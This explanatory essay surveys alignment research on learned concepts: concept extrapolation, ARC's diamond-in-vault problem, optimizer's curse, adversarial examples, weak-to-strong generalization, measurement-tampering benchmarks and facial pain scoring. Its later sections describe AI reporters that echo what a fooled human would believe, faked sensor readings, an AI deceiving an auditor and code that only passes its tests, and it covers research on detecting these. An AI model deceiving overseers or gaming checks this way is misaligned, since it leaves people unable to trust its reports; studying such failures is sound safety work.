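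*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, demonstrates this with a version of the tank legend. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks in bright weather and empty forests in dark weather, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then proposed a second candidate classifier. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show a person that the second was detecting tanks. The demonstration includes no accuracy figures, and a commenter who asked how it worked was told that details would follow in a paper.

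Armstrong regards asking people which concept was meant as a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than humans. He said on the AXRP podcast that one of the bigger challenges is having the right concept among the candidates at all. An AI trained on videos of happy people, which is close to Hibbard's proposal, might interpret its goal as more such videos or as more happy people. Armstrong thinks most of the problem is solved if both candidates are available. He expects the second to be fairly easy to find, because actual happiness fits the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do, though he hasn't proved this.

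The AI could then ask which concept was meant, or it could pursue a compromise that does reasonably well on both concepts, as the averaging agent did in *CoinRun*. Compromise doesn't work when the concepts are direct opposites, as Armstrong acknowledges. Asking works only if the person knows the answer, which is easy for a smile and much harder for flourishing.

### Extending a concept with a guarantee

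There is also a general argument that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a narrow set of examples. It was a response to ARC's puzzle about the diamond in a vault. People label the easy cases, where they can see whether the diamond is still there. A method then searches a predictive model's inner workings for a rule that also determines whether the diamond is there in harder cases.

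Suppose the method guarantees that its rule never outputs yes when the correct answer is no, and that it outputs yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Someone could then add the new case to the easy set and run the method again to get another. Combining the rules is also safe, because every yes is correct. If a suitable predictive model is always available for the next round, the process can stop only once it has covered every case, including many that nobody understands.

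By then the rule would be answering questions that depend on what people care about. If a robot surgeon turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would look normal, but it would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image would be as good as before. A system would need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds to tell that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, and that moving either across the room is harmless. It would need the same knowledge to stop before it reached such cases. Yet the easy set contained only answers to factual questions, so the information about values seems to have no source.

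The argument's proponents were looking for a proof of impossibility and said they had not found one. The weakest part of the argument is the repetition. One critic imagined a rule for deciding whether an essay is about astrology. In each round, the rule improves by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Each round correctly settles some new essays, but the rule never learns anything more about astrology. The proponents accepted the example and suggested requiring each round to settle a certain percentage of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger guarantee.

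Errors can also accumulate. If one new label in 1,024 is wrong, half a million rounds will add about 500 false labels to the examples that later rounds treat as true. Other critics objected that repetition can't extract more information than the original examples contained. The proponents agreed, but replied that nobody knows how much information that is, and that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation.

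A more practical reply is that the rule could label some cases "unclear", and a system choosing between plans could stick to those with a clear answer. The system can make sure that nobody burns in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. This seems right for many plans, but it doesn't solve the problem of the dog, which looks like a clear case to anyone who doesn't know about mirrored molecules.

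The argument does not show that safe extension is impossible, and its claim that factual labels contain no information about values is too strong. People distinguish healthy animals from sick ones partly based on what they want for them, so examples of healthy dogs contain some information about what people want. A model that has also learned biochemistry from human writing could work out that the mirrored dog would starve, and could easily guess that its owner would not want that.

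The argument is stronger about the narrow dataset itself. The labels in HappyFaces don't indicate whether anyone cares about the word or the expression, so a person has to supply that information. Even asking might not help with the dog, because an owner who saw pictures of the original dog and the mirrored one would see two healthy dogs.

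## Generated faces and the image that scores highest

Unlike classifiers, which sort existing pictures, image generators make new ones, and by 2022 they could make faces that looked like photographs of real people. Katja Grace (2022), writing for the research group AI Impacts, took this as evidence that machines might learn human values too. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

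One step in that argument is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything people want from the future but forgot boredom, a machine following the list might replay one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist had anything obviously wrong with them, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, just as an adult listing human values might leave out boredom, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes.

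Small mistakes in an AI's values may be tolerable, because people's values differ and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went. Grace therefore thought of acceptable values as a region, and asked whether training would produce values inside it. She expected more data to bring a system's values closer to that region, unless the system was only pretending to share people's values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

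### The most facelike image

Soares answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When asked to explain, he granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but said that if someone asks it for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face.

Commenters disagreed about which image would score highest. One suggested the most probable output of a generator. StyleGAN2, a generator of the kind behind the website, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. That list produces an ordinary face. A critic replied that this was the wrong image to look at, and drew a comparison with essays. The most probable essay is a single word, since each further word makes a text less probable, but someone who wants a very good essay wants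 the one that scores highest for quality.

Grace's defenders pointed out that she had claimed that learned models don't leave out anything important, and had never claimed that a face detector's highest-scoring image would be a face. The generated faces do support her claim. Whether that is enough depends on how someone uses the learned concept.

### Generators and scorers

A generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). If it has learned well, it produces each kind of image about as often as that kind appears in its training data. A scorer s gives a number to any image at all, including images unlike anything in its training data. A program can then search for the image with the highest score:

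x* = argmax over all images x of s(x)

A 224-by-224-pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all possible combinations of those numbers look like static. A good generator almost never produces such images, but the scorer gives every image a rating, so a search for the highest rating can select one that looks like static.

The faces Grace looked at came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which a generator trains against a scorer called the discriminator. The discriminator rates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph, and the generator learns to raise that rating. The discriminator also keeps learning, from real photographs and the generator's latest attempts, so any trick the generator finds soon stops working. One commenter predicted that if someone froze the discriminator and went on training the generator, the faces would become strange.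 Hibbard's 2001 design froze its happiness recogniser in much the same way. Engineers can keep correcting a discriminator because they have plenty of real photographs of faces.

A concept of value works more like a scorer for an agent that has to choose, because the agent has to rank outcomes, including some with no precedent. A system that could only produce typical examples of people doing well would not help much in deciding whether a new kind of city would suit them.

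Still, planning doesn't have to mean searching for a maximum. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for making images to order, start from random noise and remove it step by step. A classifier can steer this process towards a category y. Roughly speaking, the model then draws images with probability proportional to

p(x) · p(y | x)^w

Here p(x) is how common image x is in the training data, p(y | x) is the classifier's probability that x shows y, and w sets how strongly the classifier influences the output. At w = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at w = 1 the model produces typical pictures of y. As w grows, p(y | x) increasingly outweighs p(x), and the process gets closer to searching for the image that maximizes p(y | x). A diffusion planner uses the same method with action sequences instead of images and a desired result instead of y.

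A supporter of this approach argued that such a planner would not produce the equivalent of a monstrous face, because p(x) keeps its plans realistic. The supporter worried instead about a realistic plan for the wrong thing, as if someone asked for a picture of a happy person and got a convincing picture of a corpse. That could happen if the planner improved and the scorer didn't, so the supporter proposed retraining them together, and acknowledged that stronger steering produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

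Critics answered that p(x) gives this protection by favouring what is typical. That is a minor limitation with faces, which are common in pictures, but people want advanced AI partly for plans that nobody has thought of. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would make nightmarish images if a classifier steered it towards faces. Typical plans aren't always safe either, since a person might well try to build a dangerous machine. The planner could go beyond what people have done by learning from its own simulated plans, but p(x) would then offer less assurance, because nobody would have seen how those plans turn out.

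Sampling also leaves rare failures. A generator that produces green goo once in a million pictures is very good, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that makes millions of decisions, any of which might be a disaster.

### Why searching exposes errors

If a score is never wrong by more than ε, the item with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best item. In the worst case, the score understates the best item by ε and overstates the chosen one by ε. So choosing the highest score does little harm if errors are small everywhere, which supports Grace's argument. But after training, we usually know only that errors are small on familiar cases. One critic objected that Grace treats the difference between two sets of values as a single distance, when the two sets might agree in most circumstances and differ enormously in a few.

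A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. For a candidate with score s,

expected true value = s · 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8s

This also holds for the top-scoring candidate, because the search chooses by score alone. On average, a fifth of the winning score is error. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than it looked.

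| Candidates searched | Average top score | Average true value of the winner | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The error in the highest score grows as the search widens, but the highest-scoring image keeps getting better, so anyone who knows about this error can discount the score and keep searching.

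Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, change this. Suppose the error still has a variance of 0.25 but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have that variance. Most errors are now smaller than before, and a few are huge. Among a million candidates, the top score would typically be around 34, almost all of it error. For a very high score s, the expected true value is about 4/s, so the top candidate's would be roughly 0.1, hardly better than that of a candidate picked at random. Using the same scorer to pick the best of ten would do far better. Searching more candidates eventually makes the choice worse, even though the scorer is just as accurate on ordinary candidates.

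Real scorers don't make independent random errors, and a program searching for the highest-scoring image usually doesn't try images at random. It can calculate which changes to an image would raise the score fastest and make them, which may lead it to errors that a random search would never find.

### Maximising a classifier's score

With an ordinary classifier, this kind of search tends to produce images that fail Soares's test. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), editing an image to raise an ordinary classifier's score for a category produces changes that are meaningless and too slight to see. After these edits, the classifier can label a picture of a dog as a cat even though it still looks exactly like a dog. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to make a system go wrong.

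Google's DeepDream restricts the search for the highest-scoring image. *MAGIC* (2022) describes this family of methods as optimising an image under a constraint that pushes it to resemble a natural one. The results are mesmerising and contain recognisable parts, but one commenter in a discussion of diamond maximizers called the creatures in them "lovecraftian dog-slugs".

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed the classifier instead. They used adversarial training, which minimises the error on the worst nearby version of each training image:

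min over weights *θ* of the average over images (x, y) of (max over small changes δ of error(x + δ, y))

For ImageNet, they limited δ to a length of 3, treating each image as a point with 150,528 coordinates between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly, shifts each coordinate by less than 1% of its range. The method needs no extra labels because it relies on the assumption that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows.

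To generate an image, the team started from a blurry random pattern with roughly the colours and layout of the chosen category. A program then changed the image in 60 steps to raise the classifier's score for that category, keeping it within a distance of 40 from the starting point. The results were recognisable animals and objects. In another demonstration, with nine broad categories of animal, the program started from photographs of other animals and took 500 small steps, with a distance limit of 300. That limit was very loose, since two images of this size can be at most 388 apart, but the results still resembled the target animals. This is about as close as these experiments come to passing Soares's test, though the process won't necessarily find the highest-scoring image of all.

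A second scorer's ratings of these pictures were misleading. Inception Score, which uses another classifier to rate generated images, was 259.0 for the team's ImageNet pictures and 233.1 for those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. But on a measure that compares generated images with real photographs, where lower is better, the team's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their pictures were essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. Checking one learned scorer with another is therefore risky if both make similar mistakes.

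Adversarial training doesn't remove shortcuts either. The team trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, with a version of the method that limits the change to each pixel separately. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and editing a zebra image to raise its "horse" score did not produce a convincing horse. Blue sky is a large feature that survives small changes to pixels, so a classifier can rely on it and still be robust. Still, maximising the score showed people what the classifier had learned without anyone having to collect pictures of horses under grey skies. Another version, which limited the total change, did better on the same animals.

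Robustness also cost accuracy. The classifier that generated the ImageNet pictures was right only 45% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### Getting good pictures from an ordinary scorer

Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated recognisable pictures without adversarial training in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of 512 numbers, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. Given a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", their program searches for an image whose list is as similar as possible to the caption's.

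Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns that scored as almost perfect matches for the caption. Fort and Whitaker instead built the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted them all together. This makes fine static harder to produce, because changes spread across the coarse layers too. At each step the program also shifted the image at random and added noise, so only features that withstood these changes kept a high score. It usually averaged the scores of three CLIP models, though one was enough. After 100 steps it had produced coherent images of volcanoes, cities and flags. Using the shifts, noise and several models without the layers produced some structure but not a coherent image.

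CLIP evidently contains a lot of information about what volcanoes look like, which counts in favour of Grace's view that learned concepts are rich. But this doesn't show that the highest-scoring image is a volcano, because meaningless patterns can also match the caption. The method finds good pictures because it searches in a way that tends to avoid those patterns. In this respect it resembles the diffusion planner's approach more than it answers Soares.

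Fort and Whitaker also had to correct for visible flaws. CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the right words written on it, so the program sometimes wrote out the caption instead of drawing what it described. They discouraged this by subtracting part of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from its score, and used "multiple exposure" in the same way to stop the program stacking several images together. The writing problem resembles the ambiguity in HappyFaces, but nobody created it on purpose. It was easy to correct because anyone can tell the word "volcano" from a picture of one.

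The search can fool biological detectors too. Neuroscientists guided a search by the firing of face-selective neurons and found synthetic images that excited the neurons about as much as real faces did. This makes it less surprising that an artificial face detector gives its highest scores to strange images, although a neuron's response is not the same as a person's judgement. One commenter expected the face-recognising parts of a human brain to respond most strongly to strange images too. Another pointed out that people don't choose their friends by looking for whatever most strongly triggers their sense of friendship.

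### Adversarial examples as a measure of progress

In the discussion about diamond maximizers, the commenter who mentioned dog-slugs proposed using adversarial examples to track progress on ontology identification. An agent that maximises a learned concept of diamond may fill the world with things that fit the concept but aren't diamonds, just as a search for images that a classifier labels as dogs can fill a picture with things that aren't dogs. The commenter had seen the same kind of search, run on a robust classifier, turn a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another. By analogy, an agent with a robust concept of diamond should make real diamonds, and the commenter's optimism about ontology identification depended on how well research on adversarial examples went.

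Progress by this measure has been limited. Adversarial training greatly improved the images in 2019, but Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that no defence against adversarial examples had yet worked at scale. They noted that altered images had fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in 2024. They also mentioned early signs that attacks on one classifier, which processes images at several resolutions, often change the images in ways people can interpret.

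The analogy covers optimization pressure well, which most of the earlier vision tests left out. It doesn't cover a change of ontology, since the classifier represents images the same way throughout the search. Adversarial training also depends on knowing which changes don't matter. An image of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change to every pixel, but moving the decimal point in a prescription can kill the patient. Someone would have to work out which changes to a plan are harmless, and that requires some of the knowledge the scorer is supposed to learn.

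Another objection is that people can recognise a bad face on sight. Researchers can look at any image a search produces, tell whether it has fooled the classifier, and train on the failure. People are much less reliable judges of whether a plan will turn out well, so a search may find plans that fool both them and the scorer. Success with images therefore shouldn't be treated as success with values. Failure with images is more informative, because a scorer that fails under search even when people can check every result will probably also fail when they can't.

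Some alignment researchers would rather avoid searching for the highest-scoring option. They compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants only a high rating from their mother for working hard. As the second child gets cleverer, it has more reason to look for ways to fool her, while the first has none. On this view, an agent that cares about diamonds needn't search for whatever its own diamond detector scores highest, and may consider only two or three plans. Critics reply that the process that produced those plans may have selected for the same errors. The child who wants to work hard may also have learned a slightly wrong idea of what hard work is.

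How robust a scorer needs to be depends partly on what uses it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a more capable system is more likely to exploit a learned helper, such as a scorer, if the system is trained to maximise the helper's output. The risk is lower if the helper checks something largely unrelated to the system's goal. Developers could therefore use the same imperfect concept of harm with less risk to review finished plans than to supply the reward in training, provided they don't keep asking for new plans until one passes, because that would again be a search for whatever the scorer accepts.

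## Experiments that hide the true labels

People can check a picture far more easily than a plan, which is a serious objection to using vision as a testbed. One good reply is to hide the true labels from the method being tested and use them only to score the result.

### The diamond in the vault

Much of this work goes back to a thought experiment from ARC. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions that lead to good-looking pictures. The system has to guard a diamond in a vault, which is an easier job than the diamond maximizer's. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera keep showing a diamond. To predict that picture, the AI may have to infer that someone tampered with the camera, although the picture doesn't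 show this. Such information is the AI's latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the AI to report it.

The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using correct answers supplied by people. The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what is true according to the AI's model, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), a human simulator translates the observations correctly but then fills in the rest by reasoning as a person would. A direct translator can still be wrong, because the AI's model can be wrong.

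| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The human simulator matches every label, including the false one in the hacked-camera case, where training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. If the trainers leave out every case that might have fooled them, both reporters get perfect scores, so the trainers can't use the labels to choose between them. Better sensors and expert labellers would help with this theft, but not with one that also fools the experts.

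The result then depends on which reporter is easier to learn. If the AI's model describes the world in terms very unlike ours, translating those terms into statements about diamonds could take more computation than imitating a person. *ARC's first technical report* describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as closely related to ontology identification.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. But ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to each main type of proposal. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the camera view stays the same, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the view. But a reporter could vary its answers by randomly picking among the stories that fit the view.

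Another proposal is that trainers could penalise abrupt changes in the AI's answers. In its example, a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, working faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator would say that the diamond was gone every time, while a human simulator would abruptly change its answer at the tenth attempt. However, the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the AI's internal state but greatly changes the situation described. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

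ARC rejects a proposal if it can think of any plausible way the proposal could fail. That makes sense when searching for guarantees, but a counterexample doesn't show how often training would go wrong.

### Weak labels for a strong model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The OpenAI team used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. A copy of the strong model trains on the true labels, to show how well the strong model could have done. The strong model might just learn to copy the weak one's mistakes, much like a human simulator. The team hoped that the strong model already had roughly the right concept from earlier training, and that flawed labels would be enough to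 bring it out.

In their vision experiment, the weak model was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models were two DINO networks, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and the team used these labels to train a new last layer on each DINO network. They tested the results on another 10,000 photographs, of which AlexNet itself classified 56.6% correctly. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

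PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The better DINO network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the true ones:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

So the student outperformed its teacher, but the flawed labels still lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. The other DINO network reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. Its PGR is higher, even though it is the less accurate classifier, because its ceiling was closer to the teacher's accuracy.

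Most of the study used language models related to GPT-4, on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to learning what people value, so the poor result matters, but Burns and colleagues didn't know why it was so much worse.

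They also tried training the student partly on its own opinions. For each question, the training target became

(1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's own yes-or-no answer

with α rising to 0.75 for the largest students. This lets a confident student disagree with its teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

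### Mistakes that are easy to copy

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the wrong labels are random, no simple rule predicts them, and the rule that fits the labels best is still the true one. Burns and colleagues confirmed this with science questions, where the student was far more accurate than its randomly corrupted labels. They then gave the student equally accurate labels from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own features. The student could reproduce this teacher's reasoning, including its mistakes, and hardly improved on the teacher.

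In a more extreme test, each question included a sentence stating the weak model's answer. The strong model could easily copy that answer, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence method, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, though the drop was smaller on a few tasks.

The team says its setup differs from the real problem in two ways. The first is that its students weren't very good at imitating weak models, and the larger ones copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. A future AI trained on human writing may be extremely good at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong, so the results may be too optimistic.

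The other difference is that knowledge can leak in from pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. People wrote that text, and it probably contains many of the test questions in some form. GPT-4 had therefore already seen people perform these tasks well, whereas a superhuman system may know things that no person has written down. The DINO experiment avoids this problem because its networks had never seen a classification label. Though only one experiment, it suggests that leakage doesn't explain the whole effect.

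### Real diamonds and faked readings

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test much closer to the vault. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once so that a result looks good when it isn't. The first dataset consists of short programs in which a "vault" starts with a "diamond" inside, and a protector and a robber then each run some code. Three measurements record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond".

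In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. Other lines of the program make the vault always report a diamond's shine and print "Diamond". All three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone, so this is a fake positive. In a real positive, the readings are positive and the diamond is there.

The training data has two parts. The trusted set contains 5,000 simple programs in which the readings always match the truth, like the cases that human labellers fully understand. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs, some of them more complicated, and a tenth of these are fake positives. The method gets all the readings but no labels showing which positives are fake. The score is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones, so random guessing scores 0.5.

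One of the best methods looks for incomplete tampering. Roger and colleagues train a language model to predict the readings, then train a small classifier on the model's internal state to tell trusted programs from untrusted ones whose readings contradict each other. A contradiction suggests that someone faked some readings and missed others. If successful tampering looks similar inside the model, the classifier should detect it too. The method scored 0.93. The paper describes the best methods in one place as close to a classifier trained on the hidden true labels, and in another as not close.

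The methods also worked about as well on kinds of tampering absent from the training programs. But there are signs that they relied on patterns in the artificial data. The scores barely changed when the team replaced the programming keywords with arbitrary letters so that a model could make little use of what it knew about code.

It's also unclear which concept the successful classifiers had learned. "The diamond is there" and "nobody tampered" are usually both true or both false, but sometimes a protector fakes a reading and the diamond stays anyway. Roger and colleagues removed such cases from the test because either concept would be good enough to discourage tampering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't tell from a score of 0.93 which of the two concepts a classifier learned.

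Results on the other three datasets were weaker:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target or has only fooled the auditor | The best method beat simple baselines but stayed far below a classifier trained on the hidden labels |
| Decide whether a text meets a condition, when other edits can imitate the signs of it | Two methods beat the baselines, but not by enough to reach the ceiling |
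| Decide whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests | No method beat the simplest baselines |

In the last task, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first one, which passes if the tests happen to be 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is the most realistic of the four tasks, although letting the model see the tests was unrealistic. A program either passes a test or fails it, so there are no botched attempts like those that revealed tampering in the vault. Nothing in any of the datasets was optimized to evade the detectors, which Roger and colleagues name as a limitation.

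### Later results

The AlexNet result depended on the teacher and student being trained on the same kind of pictures. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, again used AlexNet and a DINO network, but had AlexNet label photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers. The student trains first on the examples where all the teachers agree, then gradually learns how much weight to give each one. On data unlike what the teachers had trained on, RAVEN beat the alternatives by more than 30%. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without being told which one that was. This could help when some human labellers are better than others. It offers less protection against a mistake all the labellers make, because the student's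 first training examples would include such mistakes.

Shortcuts cause similar trouble. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers and students on Waterbirds and similar datasets. They proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student with enough examples always improves on its teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the data each learns from. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited examples. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about consistently improved its performance across ten pairs of models and required no background labels.

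By 2026 some methods were recovering much more of the gap. In earlier work, students had consistently fallen short of those trained on true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher, and describes its results as near-lossless. How to choose the teacher was still an open question in November 2026, when *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposed choosing weak teachers by what the student inherits from them.

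ARC moved to a different strategy for the vault. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the reason the camera normally shows a diamond when there is no tampering, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. If the camera shows a diamond for some other reason, someone should investigate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried a version of this in 2025, using language models' internal features to flag unusual cases, and the detectors worked well on some tasks.

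### Trusting a method where nobody has the answers

Even when the true labels are hidden from a method, they can still influence it, because researchers try many versions and keep those that score well. Burns and colleagues say that they checked their results against the true labels many times while developing their methods. The stopping point of training also matters, because a student often improves at first and then begins to copy its teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with the true labels instead of the weak ones raised the PGR by about 10 percentage points. Roger and colleagues adjusted their training without the true labels and used them only to decide which methods to feature in the paper. This is stricter, but it still favours methods that happened to score well.

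Defenders of this design can answer that researchers can test whether a method depends on such peeking. Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development to test the finished methods on something new. Others could go further by developing a method on images and testing it once on chess or medicine. If it kept working in areas its designers had never looked at, that would be good evidence that it would work in other new areas, including those where nobody can check the answers. Burns and colleagues also suggest having young schoolchildren supervise today's best models, to see whether human mistakes have the same effect as a weak model's. Some failures can also be detected without the true labels, as when a model contradicts itself.

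Sceptics can reply that nobody can check the remaining areas because the questions there are too hard for any expert. Experts may well make the same mistakes on such questions, and a model that has read enough human writing can learn to predict those mistakes. The PGR fell almost to zero under these conditions. Failure would also be hard to notice. Jeon and colleagues knew that their student had become worse than AlexNet only because they had the true labels. Without those labels, someone might have replaced AlexNet with the worse classifier.

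For now the sceptics have the better case. The methods that worked best on one task often failed on another, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which will work on a new one. Better theory could change this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, derives limits on the student's errors from the teacher's quality and how closely the student fits the teacher's labels, but applying those limits still requires knowing how good the teacher is.

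All of these experiments also assume there is a truth to hide. The diamond is either in the vault or not, whatever the camera shows. Many questions about harm are partly like this. A drug may have damaged a patient's liver even though the test results look normal, and a model that knew this could in principle report it. But the model may have no hidden fact to report about whether the damage was worth an extra year of life. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. It separately lists "something to align to", meaning a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are.

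## Pain, wellbeing and harm when people supply the labels

Some vision systems already estimate how much pain a face shows, how a video makes viewers feel or whether a picture is harmful. These concepts matter far more to people than birds or diamonds do. Nobody can check the answers directly, so researchers use people's reports and judgements as labels.

### Pain in faces

The usual way to score pain from a face is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity, or PSPI. Trained coders look at a single video frame and grade small facial movements, known as action units (AUs), mostly from 0 (absent) to 5 (strongest). They then calculate

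PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip. AU43 is closed eyes and counts as 0 or 1, so the highest possible score is 16.

Much of the research uses the UNBC-McMaster dataset, which Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, in *Painful Data*, describe. Researchers filmed 129 people with shoulder pain during a series of arm movements, and the public part of the dataset contains 200 clips of 25 of them. After each movement, the patients rated the worst pain it had caused from 0 to 10. Trained observers later rated the clips from 0 to 5. In the peak frame of one clip, the coders graded the raised cheeks 3 and the wrinkled nose 2, and the eyes were closed:

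PSPI = 0 + max(3, 0) + max(2, 0) + 1 = 6

Two other clips also peaked at 6, but the people rating the three clips did not treat them as equal.

| Movements in the peak frame | PSPI | Observer's rating (0–5) | Patient's rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheeks 3, nose 2, eyes closed | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Brow 1, cheeks 4, eyelids 4, eyes closed | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Brow 2, cheeks 3, eyes closed | 6 | 2 | 6 |

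Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReMiX-MAE* that the study that validated PSPI found a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.37 with patients' own ratings. The facial score therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in reported pain. Ratings by observers who watched the clips had a correlation of 0.74 with the patients' ratings, so faces contain more information than the formula uses. But observers saw no pain in 92 of the 200 public clips, while patients reported none in just 35. In at least 57 clips, a patient reported pain that the observer didn't see.

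Bi and colleagues also used a phone to film 36 patients with chronic pain at a clinic. Across 72 videos, the correlation between average PSPI and the patients' ratings was about −0.07. Some patients in little pain scored high because talking moved their brows and eyelids, and others reported severe pain with nearly neutral faces. Software graded these faces, using a signal for blinking in place of closed eyes, so measurement error may explain part of the drop.

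Models seem to learn the facial score, PSPI, more easily than the patient's own rating. One of the earliest systems caught 82% of the frames that showed pain by PSPI, according to *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*. Bi and colleagues gave their model the harder task of placing each patient's rating in one of five bands. It got 19 of 64 videos right, and always choosing the most common band would have got 16. In their test on the UNBC-McMaster clips, a model trained on their own videos was right 28% of the time, while always choosing the lowest band would have been right about 38% of the time.

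Before these tests, Bi and colleagues removed eight recordings in which PSPI and the patient's rating disagreed severely. This is a common way to clean data, but it assumes that the recordings are faulty. If the patients rated their pain truthfully, the recordings were examples of the concept gap between a painful face and pain.

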